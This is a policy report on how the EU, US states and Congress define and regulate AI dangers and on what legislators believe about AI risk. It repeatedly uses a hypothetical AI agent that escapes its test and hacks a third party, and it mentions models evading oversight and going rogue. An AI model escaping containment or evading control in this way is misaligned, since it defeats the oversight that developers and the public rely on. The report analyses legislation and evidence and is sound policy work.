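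In Europe, whether the company has to report the break-in depends on whether it signed the code. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of the laws that protect fundamental rights. The break-in would probably not qualify unless the copied files contained personal data. But signatories of the code agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models, including cyberattacks, within five days. Meta refused to sign. Even a signatory might argue that it had no duty to report, because the Act exempts research and testing on a model that is not yet on the market.

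No federal law required OpenAI to tell Congress about its own case. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, had to ask the company to answer 16 questions by 1 October, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026).

### The definition New York gave up

New York's legislators first wrote a rule that would probably have required a report of the break-in. The bill they introduced in 2025, published by the New York State Senate, required a report whenever certain events gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of "critical harm". These events included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" and the critical failure of a technical control. An agent that broke out of its test and hacked a third party would fit both descriptions, whether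 or not it had lied to anyone.

The legislature passed a version in June 2025 that kept this principle. An incident was reportable if it caused critical harm or gave demonstrable evidence that such harm had become more likely, according to the law firm Willkie (2025). But Governor Kathy Hochul wanted changes and reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026). She and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, settled on a compromise that took much of its wording from California's law. She signed the original bill in December 2025 and, in March 2026, the amendment that rewrote it (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

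The June version would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. The rewrite also removed this rule and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

The new text was stricter in some ways. The threshold fell from 100 people killed or seriously injured to just over 50. Large developers now have to explain how they manage the risks of using their models internally, including the risk that a model evades their oversight. New York also kept its 72-hour deadline and created an office to enforce the law.

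New York's final text kept most of the older definition's vagueness and stopped covering agents that escape without lying. The older definition used the vague phrase "increased risk", which might have led a cautious company to report every odd thing an agent did, until officials could not pick out the serious cases. The final text also makes the company judge whether catastrophic risk has increased.

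A better definition might not depend on a theory of the danger. A law could require a report whenever a model gains unauthorised access to a computer outside its developer's control. Investigators can establish that this happened without first deciding whether it was a security lapse, an accident or an early loss of control.

### The danger behind each federal proposal

Members of Congress have proposed rules for very different dangers. The table includes a draft that the AI company Anthropic wrote and has shown to lawmakers.

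| Proposal | Danger it assumes | Main remedy | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal's evaluation bill | Loss of control and weapons in hostile hands | Government testing before release | Introduced in September 2025 |
| House shutdown bill | Loss of control | Developers keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their systems | Before the House in September 2026 |
| Klobuchar's bill | Nuclear and biological threats that AI makes possible | Testing with government experts | No text published by mid-September 2026 |
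| Sanders and Casar's bill | Superintelligence, whether rogue or in the wrong hands | A permanent ban, and a pause on advanced AI | Introduced in September 2026 |
| Cantwell's framework | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, loss of control, agents escaping from tests | Federal standards, continuous testing and audits | Outline published in October 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft | Biological weapons, cyberattacks and models evading control | A court can suspend a model | Shown to lawmakers by October 2026 |

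The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would have the Department of Energy test advanced systems before anyone could deploy them. Its definition of a loss-of-control scenario is unusually wide and includes a system operating beyond the scope its designers or operators intended. That covers the break-in, but also a customer service chatbot that starts giving legal advice. This is less of a problem because the bill applies only to the most advanced systems.

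The bipartisan shutdown bill in the House deals only with loss of control. According to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*, Ted Lieu, one of the bill's sponsors, told CNN that people have to be able to turn off AI systems that go rogue. The bill would do little to stop a terrorist who uses an open-weight model, because the developer cannot switch that model off.

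Senator Amy Klobuchar's proposal had the opposite focus. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* describes a planned bill on catastrophic risks from nuclear or biological threats, which the Republican Ted Cruz also hoped to advance. LaCasse reports that the talks behind the bill resulted in large part from the resignation of a researcher who feared that self-improving AI would wipe out humanity. If both accounts are right, fear of self-improving AI created pressure for a bill that was mainly about nuclear and biological threats. This mismatch matters because a test of whether a model helps someone make a virus would not show the government whether that model was likely to escape.

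The plan seems to have expanded during the negotiations. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) reports that senators were considering making companies show that they take reasonable precautions against harm. This duty does not depend on one threat model, since a court could apply it to a bioweapon or an escaped AI agent. But it postpones deciding which precautions are reasonable. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups worried that the talks could let the industry police itself.

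A framework from Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee that handles technology, comes closest to covering the test case directly. It would make developers report incidents involving dangerous cyber capabilities, failures of critical safeguards or loss of control over agents. As MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* describes them, these categories include incidents in which no one is hurt. Cantwell also wants human oversight of decisions about jobs, health care and credit, so hers is one of the few federal proposals to cover both frontier dangers and ordinary accidents.

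Anthropic's draft uses the states' high thresholds to limit when the government may act, rather than what companies must report. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge for the order. The agent in the test case might well stay in use, because $2 million of damage is weak evidence that a billion-dollar disaster is imminent.

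### Banning superintelligence

The most far-reaching bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

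Developers facing these penalties need to know exactly what is illegal. A press release reproduced in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* defines a superintelligence as an AI that exceeds human cognitive performance "across most domains" or is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity.

The first test does not specify a danger. It would outlaw a system that beat people at law, medicine and mathematics but never acted on its own, even though that system had no tendency to escape and perhaps no setting that would allow it. The second test does specify a danger, but a developer could hardly check for it before building the system. Sanders and Casar could answer that this is why they want a pause, with the new department approving each advanced system before anyone deploys it. Someone who thinks people might not recover from the first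 failure would accept banning some harmless systems.

Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that the day before the bill appeared, President Trump told the United Nations that American government documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" because he thought "artificial" made it sound fake. The term would then be ambiguous, because a federal form could use it for a spam filter while the bill's criminal ban used it for a machine able to overthrow the government.

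### Promises and stalled bills

By mid-October 2026 Congress had not passed any of these proposals. The Senate had recessed for the midterm elections without advancing a package, and the Sanders bill had little chance in a Republican Congress. In October three Democratic senators led by Mark Warner introduced another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

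The federal government has relied on voluntary arrangements in the meantime. An executive order in June created a process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. In August the administration introduced a voluntary security review, but by mid-September it had not published the details, so outsiders could not tell which dangers the reviewers looked for or how serious a finding had to be before the reviewers objected to a release.

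On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. These management measures would suit almost any danger, so the signatories did not need to agree on which danger they were addressing. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, and a company that kept quiet about a break-in by its AI agent might violate the accord without breaking a federal reporting law.

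A federal law could reduce what regulators learn. The Senate draft would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), and Anthropic's draft would override some of them. If Congress passed a law about nuclear and biological threats and overrode every state rule on frontier models, California would lose its clause on deceptive models without a replacement. A coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked senators to set a minimum standard and let states go beyond it.

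### Passing a law without settling the argument

None of the laws in force or awaiting their start date required legislators to agree on which danger was worst. The three state laws list weapons, unsupervised crimes and loss of control together, so a legislator who feared only one of them could still vote for the whole list, much as Omar and Ruth could both accept incident reporting. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) classifies the Illinois bill as broadly bipartisan.

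This helped the laws pass, and it gave companies nearly the same definitions in three large states. It may also have affected which duties survived. Requiring companies to publish a framework and report disasters makes sense whichever danger one fears. But New York dropped a proposed ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, which would have required someone to decide how much risk is unreasonable. The governor's wish to match California may explain that decision better than any disagreement about the danger, so the example is suggestive at most.

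EU legislators instead agreed on a phrase broad enough for almost everyone to accept, and left the list of dangers to a code that experts could revise without amending the Act. That flexibility leaves a company that refuses to sign the code less certain about which risks it must assess, and officials less certain about what it will report.

The American failure is harder to interpret. Members of Congress fear different things, but they also had little time before the elections, faced heavy lobbying and a president who opposed new limits, and disagreed about whether to override state laws. They might have failed even if they had agreed on the danger.

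From January 2027, a California state agency must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer in the state's AI law. The yearly review does not have to consider what counts as a catastrophic risk or a critical safety incident. New York's new office can recommend changes to any part of that state's law, but its first report is not due until January 2028.

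## What do legislators believe about AI risk?

A bill shows which danger its sponsor wants to act on, but it is weak evidence of what other legislators believe. To study those beliefs, researchers and journalists have surveyed legislators, classified their public statements and read records of their debates. Most of this work measures whether legislators like AI or want to regulate it, and much less of it measures which dangers they expect.

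### One roundtable, many worries

In April 2026, a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee held a roundtable on AI and American power with company executives and academics. AP reported that the members who spoke had very different worries. For each worry, the table adds the kind of danger it seems to belong to and an example of a rule that might reduce it.

| Member | Worry | Kind of danger | Possible rule |
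|---|---|---|---|
| James Walkinshaw (Democrat) | Federal workers may be giving chatbots sensitive data | Accident | Limits on the tools officials may use |
| William Timmons (Republican) | People use AI to make pornographic images of others | Misuse | A criminal ban |
| John McGuire (Republican) | An AI system could block lethal military action on moral grounds | Hard to place | Standards for military AI |
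| Yassamin Ansari (Democrat) | AI uses a lot of energy and could affect the climate | Structural | Energy rules for data centres |
| Dave Min (Democrat) | AI's effects on ordinary people could lead to a revolution | Structural | Help for displaced workers |
| Eli Crane (Republican) | The AI race could end in humanity's destruction | Probably loss of control | Oversight of training |

Legislators' worries didn't divide neatly by party, and few of these rules would help with more than one worry. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, didn't trust Congress to set sensible limits in time. Eric Burlison, a Republican, asked how congressional districts could attract AI companies. Many members shared an unease about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model.

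We would expect this if Congress had no shared view of the risks, but it isn't proof. Members at a public meeting have a reason to raise something their colleagues haven't mentioned, and Crane may worry about fake pornography as much as Timmons does. To find out, someone would have to give every member the same list of dangers and ask how likely and serious each one is.

### The party split in Congress

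Members of Congress divide much more clearly by party over whether AI needs new rules. In 2026 the news site NOTUS collected public statements and bills from as many members as it could and classed 256 members, just under half of Congress, as "critical", "positive" or "mixed". (Its party totals of 134 Democrats, 118 Republicans and three independents add up to 255.) Nearly 70 per cent of the Republicans were generally positive about AI, and nearly 60 per cent of the Democrats were generally critical. Fewer than 15 per cent in each party took the opposite view.

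The split seems to have grown quickly. In 2024, a House task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats agreed on 85 recommendations. Seth Magaziner, a Democratic member of Congress, told NOTUS that much of this cooperation had since "ground to a halt", and partly blamed President Trump's hands-off approach.

NOTUS acknowledges that its sorting was subjective. It emailed every member to check the result; ten gave interviews and 38 others sent statements. Some Democrats' staff objected that "critical" was too simple, and NOTUS ended up with a dozen fewer Democrats in that category. One of them was Min, whom NOTUS had classed as critical because he warned of a revolution. His statement in reply also praised AI's innovations as exciting. Without these changes, nearly 70 per cent of the Democrats would have counted as critical, about the same as the share of Republicans who counted as positive.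 Only one Republican office asked for a change, saying its member was very positive rather than mixed.

The corrections may have made the database more accurate, but they also let members choose how they would look in an election year. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told NOTUS that the AI industry was spending a tremendous amount on the campaign, which affects members of Congress. A Democrat who privately fears AI may therefore prefer to be called "mixed".

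The categories also mix beliefs about AI with beliefs about government. A member who sponsored a bill for stronger safeguards usually counted as critical, and one who wanted deregulation usually counted as positive. Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican, described AI to NOTUS as a matter of economic competitiveness, national security and China. Someone with this view could think AI is extremely dangerous in Chinese hands and want fewer rules at home for that reason.

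### How many members expect something extreme?

Another attempt to map opinion in Congress, from January 2026, focused more narrowly on how seriously members took artificial general intelligence. One AI model searched for each member's public statements, and another used them to score the member. Roughly 20 members clearly took it seriously, and the scores showed no obvious relationship with ideology. The search found nothing substantial from 151 members. The person who ran the project checked some of the scores and thought them reasonable but noisy.

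This result is compatible with the one from NOTUS, because members who expect AI to become extremely powerful can still disagree about what to fear. The January list named ten Democrats, ten Republicans and Bernie Sanders, an independent. Six of the Republicans and one of the Democrats were concerned mainly or only about losing a race with China. Bruce Westerman, an Arkansas Republican, had wondered whether humankind would have been better off without discovering AI, but he thought somebody was going to win the race. A party pattern did appear in the model's scores for concern about a risk to all humanity, where most of the highest-scoring members were Democrats.

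Both results could also be true because about 20 people are less than a tenth of the 256 in NOTUS's database. They could be evenly divided between the parties while most of the others followed their party. A modest party difference would also be hard to see among so few people.

A newer count, in Amram's *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (2026), is much higher. It builds on the January work and grades members of the next Congress on their public statements about catastrophic risk from AI. Amram counts 42 of the 100 senators and 120 of the 435 representatives as taking the risk seriously in their statements. Anthropic's model Claude graded the members first. Amram then checked the grades for nearly all the senators, but was less thorough with the House.

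The difference between about 20 members in January and 162 ten months later doesn't show how much the number of worried members grew. The January figure counted people who took artificial general intelligence seriously, while Amram counts people who take catastrophic risk seriously, and someone can fear an AI-aided pandemic without expecting AI to match humans at everything. Some of the members are also different. Between the two counts, the alarm of September 2026 gave many members a reason to make a statement.

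Most such statements fit the lowest of the three levels of agreement, that a danger is possible. Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator to whom Amram gives the top grade, made a strong claim when he wrote that frontier models "pose risks for all of humanity today", but without explaining how the harm would happen or how likely it is. Don Beyer, a Democratic representative, came closer to giving a probability when he argued that even a 1 in 1,000 chance of human extinction would be too high to ignore. Two members with the same grade could want very different laws.

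Members of the same party can also disagree about how urgently to act. In September, Republican House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that rushing to regulate would lose the race with China, while fellow Republican Anna Paulina Luna wanted a special session on AI, according to The Straits Times.

### What the parties agreed on before ChatGPT

Older surveys show much more agreement. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026, *How New Issues Become Polarized*) emailed a questionnaire to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, nearly a year before ChatGPT appeared. Replies came from 129 legislative offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2 per cent. Nobody from California or Texas took part, and Republicans made up 65 per cent of the sample, compared with 54 per cent of all state legislators.

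Of those who replied, 96 per cent wanted AI to be managed carefully, and 65 per cent thought it better to start regulating at once than to wait. The parties did not differ significantly on when to start, but they differed more on who should act and on particular uses of AI.

| View | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76 | 70 |
| Would support a law on data privacy | 70 | 61 |
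| Government should regulate AI formally | 67 | 38 |
| Risks outweigh benefits in personalised recommendations | 53 | 48 |
| Risks outweigh benefits in self-driving cars | 28 | 31 |
| Risks outweigh benefits in automating jobs | 30 | 18 |
| Risks outweigh benefits in policing | 51 | 18 |
| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65 | 29 |

The wide gaps between the parties, such as those on policing and weapons, are unlikely to be due to chance. The apparent agreement is less certain because the sample included only about 43 Democrats. Even if the respondents had been a random sample, the true party difference on social and ethical risks could have been as large as 20 points. The respondents were probably not typical, since legislators who answer an email about AI are likely to be more interested in AI than those who don't.

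The wording also matters, because hardly anyone would say that a powerful technology should be managed carelessly. The 96 per cent therefore includes people who may agree on nothing else. The questionnaire introduced AI with examples such as spam filters, facial recognition and self-driving cars. It had no questions about AI-aided biological weapons or a system that nobody could switch off, so it can't show whether state legislators agreed on the dangers that prompted the 2026 bills.

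*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz et al., 2025) provides another baseline, from surveys of local officials in 2022 and again in 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI a common topic. The officials expected harms such as surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation, and many felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. As in the state survey, the parties agreed more about what AI would do than about what government should do about it. Democrats supported regulation more strongly, but Republican support grew between the two years.

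These surveys make it hard to argue that Republicans were always bound to oppose AI regulation. But they don't show that individual Republicans changed their minds, because local officials don't face the same donors or party leaders as members of Congress.

### Four triggers of a party fight

To find out how a new issue becomes partisan, Jacobson and colleagues also studied AI laws that three states passed between 2019 and 2022. They read committee testimony, floor speeches and voting records, and identified four possible triggers:

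- **Competing problem definitions.** Legislators describe what is wrong in ways that suit one party, for example as racial bias or as secrecy.
- **Preferred policy tools.** The remedy revives an old argument, such as how large government should be.
- **Stakeholder participation.** Legislators take cues from the companies, campaigners and experts who testify.
- **Placement in a policy subsystem.** A subsystem is the established network of officials, interest groups and ideas around a subject such as insurance or criminal justice. A bill that lands in one may inherit its quarrels.

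| Law | Main problem debated | Remedy | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019: risk scores for defendants awaiting trial | Bias at first, then secrecy | Public access to information about the tools | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019: AI analysis of video job interviews | Privacy and transparency | Notice and consent | Bipartisan |
| Illinois, 2021: AI that decides who gets an in-person interview | Racial bias | Employers report applicants' race and ethnicity | A small group of Republicans opposed it |
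| Colorado, 2021: AI in insurance pricing | Discrimination | Insurers test themselves and report | Party-line vote |
| Colorado, 2022: facial recognition | Several, including racial discrimination | A pause on new purchases by police and schools | Republicans divided |

The Idaho bill originally required proof that the risk-scoring tools were free of bias. One opponent denied that such bias existed. A representative of the state's defence lawyers said that the existing bail system, which the tools might replace, was the real injustice. The Republican sponsor, Greg Chaney, responded by emphasising that nobody could see how much weight a tool gave to each factor. After the bill narrowly cleared committee, its supporters removed the bias requirement, and the legislature passed it unanimously.

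Chaney had help from the American Bail Coalition, which represents companies that insure bail. These companies lose business if courts use risk scores to release more people without bail, so they had a commercial reason to support regulation. The coalition's director was central to drafting and amending the bill. Some of Idaho's agreement therefore depended on an industry that AI threatened, and not every bill will have such an ally.

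The two Colorado laws suggest that strong remedies aren't always the reason legislators fight over a bill. The insurance law passed on a party-line vote, even though it only required companies to test themselves and report, with no enforcement. The facial recognition law stopped public bodies from buying new systems, yet it won support from some of the Republicans who had spoken against the insurance law.

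The two bills drew very different witnesses. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed the insurance bill or asked for radical changes, while 12 civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified on that bill. All six academics who testified on the facial recognition bill supported its restrictions, and only two witnesses opposed them. The facial recognition bill also covered schools as well as the police, which helped keep it out of the usual argument about crime. Jacobson and colleagues call this kind of choice "subsystem shopping", because a bill's supporters look for the subject area where it will meet the least resistance.

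Several triggers changed at once in these cases, so the comparison cannot show which one mattered most. The insurance and facial recognition bills differed in problem definition, witnesses and subject. Jacobson and colleagues also studied only laws that passed, so they would have missed any trigger that stopped a bill in committee and may underestimate how much damage a party fight can do.

### Did it help to be vague?

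Jacobson and colleagues conclude that the two parties could cooperate more easily while the problem remained vague. Legislators in both parties accepted "social and ethical risks" as a reason to act, but they split along party lines when the discussion turned to racial bias. The researchers suggest that vagueness may be a useful strategy for getting some regulation started, though it could make the resulting law harder to implement.

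Identifying the danger first may help lawmakers write a better-aimed bill, but a sponsor who states exactly who is being harmed, and how, may lose the votes to pass it. Idaho legislators won unanimous support for their bill by removing the part that dealt with bias directly. A defendant's lawyer could look for bias in the published information, but the law no longer required anyone to show that the tool was fair.

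The Idaho case only partly supports being vague, however. "Nobody can see how the tool weighs each factor" is at least as specific a problem as bias, and it pointed directly to a remedy. It was probably easier to accept because neither party had a fixed position on it. Jacobson and colleagues similarly find that bipartisan action is more likely when AI seems to create a new problem than when it seems to worsen an old and divisive one. A sponsor could therefore be precise about the danger and still avoid a party fight by choosing one on which neither party has taken a position.

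In principle, loss of control could be such a danger. Sanders and Josh Hawley, a Republican, disagree about a great deal, but both have proposed strict rules against it. The four triggers could still apply. If the rule creates a new federal agency, it will revive the argument about the size of government. If the main witnesses are technology companies, Republicans may pay more attention to them than Democrats do. In the state survey, Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did among the groups policymakers should listen to.

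Agreement on a vague problem may also disappear when legislators have to be specific. Jacobson and colleagues call some of the early cooperation a "pseudo-consensus". Democrats may have accepted a weak rule as a first step, while Republicans accepted it to avoid a stronger one. Mary Flowers, an Illinois Democrat, worried that merely telling applicants about AI would give employers cover to use it without preventing discrimination. When the legislature turned to reporting applicants' race two years later, some Republicans refused to support it. The early law had passed with broad support, but that support did not show that the parties agreed on where regulation should lead.

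### Legislators outside the United States

Evidence from other countries is more limited. The polling company YouGov questioned 108 British members of Parliament in May 2023 for Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023). Forty-four per cent felt optimistic about AI, and only 23 per cent felt they understood what it meant for citizens and society.

DIGIT reports that 67 per cent of members were uncomfortable with the spread of AI-generated content and 46 per cent with AI deciding credit scores and insurance premiums. The government planned to leave AI to existing regulators, but according to Verdict, 69 per cent of members lacked confidence in those regulators, and this doubt was common in both main parties. British politicians could therefore agree that the government's plan was weak without agreeing on which danger was worst.

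The sample matched the make-up of the House of Commons, but with 108 people each percentage could be wrong by about nine points. The results are also old, as voters have since elected a new House. Appraise, which paid for the poll, campaigns on AI policy and had an interest in showing that members needed to know more.

Researchers studying the European Parliament have relied on documents and hearings. CAIS's *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer's study of the stories about AI in parliamentary documents from 2020 to 2024. These stories hardly changed, even after ChatGPT came out. They expressed confidence that governments could control AI through coordinated rules, and they presented the people involved mostly as heroes and beneficiaries. *Navigating the AI frontier* (Chiappetta, 2023) analyses hearings of the Parliament's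 special committee on AI, focusing on members' views on bias, discrimination and regulation.

Individual members may have changed their minds even though the documents stayed stable. Politicians write these texts to win a majority, so the texts record an account that most members would vote for. If a member privately feared losing control of AI, that fear might not appear in them.

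## What changes legislators' views?

Nobody has run an experiment that measured what legislators believed about AI's dangers, gave some of them new information, and measured their beliefs again. The best experiments measure behaviour instead, such as whether an office opens an email or a legislator puts their name to a bill. Evidence about beliefs comes mostly from campaigners and journalists, who can't tell us what those legislators would have thought if nobody had warned them.

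### An email to 7,300 offices

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, tested what makes state legislators pay attention to AI. In late 2021 they worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 legislative offices an invitation to a webinar. Each office received one of six messages at random. Two told a story, two offered expert information, and two, as controls, gave only background on the think tank. In each pair, one message emphasised economic and technological competition and the other emphasised ethics.

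The researchers measured engagement by counting clicks on the links, webinar registrations and attendance. Compared with the control messages, expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent and stories raised it by 34 per cent, a difference small enough that Schiff and Schiff call the two equally effective. These percentages are relative to the control group's engagement. If, hypothetically, 100 of every 1,000 control offices had responded, about 128 would have responded to expert information and 134 to a story.

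The experiment measured engagement, so it can't show whether anyone came away thinking that AI was more dangerous or wanting a different law. A legislator may click on a link out of curiosity or to see what the other side is arguing, and in many offices the person who clicked was probably an aide.

According to Schiff and Schiff, ethical messages interested legislators as much as economic ones did, whatever their party, which suggests that no single danger had an advantage in getting their attention. One of the stories was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition, and another was about growing competition between the United States and China. A legislator who first hears about Williams's arrest will probably think about limits on the police, while one who first hears about China may want fewer limits on developers. Whoever reaches an office first could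 therefore strongly influence which problem it tries to solve, but the researchers didn't follow the offices long enough to find out.

Offices in well-resourced legislatures responded more, and so did offices in states with less experience of AI policy. The first finding is a problem for anyone who wants to inform legislators by email, because part-time legislatures with few staff probably need the help most.

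### Fifteen minutes with a legislator

Political scientist Adam Zelizer tested whether briefings change legislators' support for real bills. In *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*, Grossmann (2022) interviewed him about two experiments in a southern state legislature, where he worked as an unpaid intern for a group of legislators interested in veterans' affairs. In 2015 he prepared briefings on 16 bills and met about 75 legislators. For each legislator, he chose four of the bills at random and provided about a page of research and 15 minutes of discussion. He could then compare support for the bills he had explained with support for the ones he had not.

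Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, reports that briefing legislators increased cosponsorship by 60 per cent. That is about one more cosponsor for every 20 legislators briefed. The percentage is large because legislators seldom cosponsor any particular bill.

The legislators responded to the content of the research, not only to the attention. One bill had a drafting flaw, and legislators who heard a critical briefing on it became less likely to cosponsor or vote for the bill.

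Information also increased disagreement among legislators. The briefings won over those already inclined to support a bill but not those unlikely to support it. They worked best when the briefer and the legislator were similar. If AI follows the same pattern, a briefing on loss of control might persuade legislators who already distrust technology companies and leave everyone else unmoved, which would raise both average concern and disagreement.

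Zelizer returned in 2016 to find out whether information spreads between legislators. Legislators in this state shared offices, and their assistants sat in a common room and talked all day. He estimated that a briefing affected a legislator's office-mate about 60 per cent as much as it affected the legislator. (This figure is unrelated to the 60 per cent rise in cosponsorship.) So for every five legislators who supported a bill because they had been briefed, about three more supported it because a colleague had been.

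Zelizer warns against applying this rate to other subjects. Veterans' bills are popular and not very partisan, and he expects colleagues to matter less on prominent, contested issues, where legislators already know more. AI may have resembled veterans' affairs in 2021, but by late 2026 it no longer did. Support also doesn't ensure that a bill becomes law. One of the bills he studied would have stopped military trainees from losing part of a college scholarship because of their extra courses. It appealed to almost every kind of legislator but failed because it cost money.

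Christian Fong, whom Grossmann also interviewed, found a similar pattern in Congress without an experiment. He studied members who joined a committee mid-session, usually because someone had died, resigned or moved. Most committee changes follow an election, when much else in Congress changes too, so mid-session changes allow a cleaner comparison. Colleagues who had often cosponsored the new committee member's bills then voted with that member about four more times per session. That is a small change among hundreds of votes, but these colleagues already agreed 73 per cent of the time, so they had fewer disagreements to resolve.

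Neither man was studying beliefs about danger. But if a few trusted colleagues guide most votes on technical bills, it matters a great deal who sits on the committee that handles AI and which dangers those members have in mind.

### Does Congress follow the public?

Legislators might also take their concerns from voters. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, looked for signs of this in Twitter messages from 2017 to 2019. He collected about 4.9 million messages about AI from the public and 1,477 from members of Congress, and identified which discussed innovation, ethics or international competition. He then used statistical models to check whether increases in public discussion came before increases in discussion by members of Congress.

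When the public talked more about AI in general, or about innovation and AI's economic promise, members of Congress tended to follow, but they did not when the public talked more about its social and ethical harms.

Ethics came up in about 28 per cent of members' messages about AI but only 5 per cent of the public's. Members seem to have picked up this concern from someone other than the public, perhaps researchers and campaigners.

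This evidence is weaker than evidence from an experiment because the public and Congress may both have been reacting to the same events. Schiff also tracked coverage in the *New York Times* and found no other link as strong as the one from the public to Congress, but he cautions that his methods provide only suggestive evidence of causation. A tweet is a poor guide to what its author believes. The data also end three years before ChatGPT's release, at a time when few people outside the field had heard of loss of control.

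### What one campaign learned

The campaign group ControlAI tries to change beliefs about catastrophic risk directly. García Martínez reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that she briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians from several parties for the group between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Just over a third were from the House of Commons, about as many were from the House of Lords, and the rest were from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

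She found that 80 to 85 per cent were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using a chatbot for small jobs such as writing a speech. One staff member told her that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, and that even those weren't very good. A parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop it from building anything too dangerous.

One in three of the parliamentarians she met then publicly supported ControlAI's campaign, acknowledging the concern that AI could cause human extinction and calling for regulation of the most advanced systems. People had told the group at the start that no lawmaker would put their name to such strong words.

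That result shows that the position is less of a political risk than those people thought, but it doesn't show how many minds the briefings changed. García Martínez was reporting on her own campaign, and she had no comparison group. Parliamentarians who accept a 45-minute meeting about the threat from AI are probably already more worried than colleagues who ignore the invitation. Suppose, with invented figures, that 24 of 72 parliamentarians signed and that 15 of them would have signed without a briefing. The briefings would then have persuaded nine people, or one in eight. The real number could be anywhere from almost none of the signatories to all of them.

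ControlAI could find out by borrowing Zelizer's method. It could brief a random half of the willing parliamentarians, ask the whole group to sign, and then brief the rest. When asking for signatures, it could also ask everyone which dangers they thought most likely, to learn whether the briefings had changed their views of the risk.

The way García Martínez presents her case gives some reason to doubt that they would. She found that opening with how AI could escape human control seemed abrupt, so she first shows parliamentarians a 2023 statement that puts extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and lets them read the list of scientists and company heads who signed it. She then explains why those people are worried. She keeps technical detail to a minimum, since politicians need arguments they can remember and repeat.

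This is sensible advice for a campaigner, and a busy lawmaker has good reason to rely on experts. But someone who signs because Geoffrey Hinton did may agree only that the danger is possible, which is the first of the three levels of agreement.

### Who explains AI to lawmakers?

Most legislators have nobody on their staff to check what a campaigner or company tells them. García Martínez reports that a member of the House of Commons typically employs three to five people, many of whom deal mainly with constituents, and that some members of the House of Lords have no staff at all. Several parliamentarians told her that technology firms often lobbied them about AI's benefits and that they found it refreshing to hear about the risks.

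American legislators have a similar problem. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* quotes Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that trains congressional staff. He says aides increasingly come to him because their boss "wants to do something on AI" but has given them no other instructions, not even what danger to address.

Congress created its own source of advice, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1972. Over 23 years, the office produced about 750 reports at the request of committee heads. A board of a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, had to approve this work. The office cost $22 million a year, or about $45 million in today's money, when Republicans closed it in the 1990s as part of Newt Gingrich's drive for smaller government. Germany kept its equivalent office, which helped its parliament publish a study of generative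 AI within six months of ChatGPT's release.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, took over part of the work in 2019 with a science and technology team that has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute calls this "better than nothing" but not a full replacement. Zach Graves, who has argued for reviving the old office, thinks a modern version would cost close to $100 million a year. A report from a new office, commissioned by both parties, would give members the same account of the dangers to argue about, though it wouldn't make them agree about AI.

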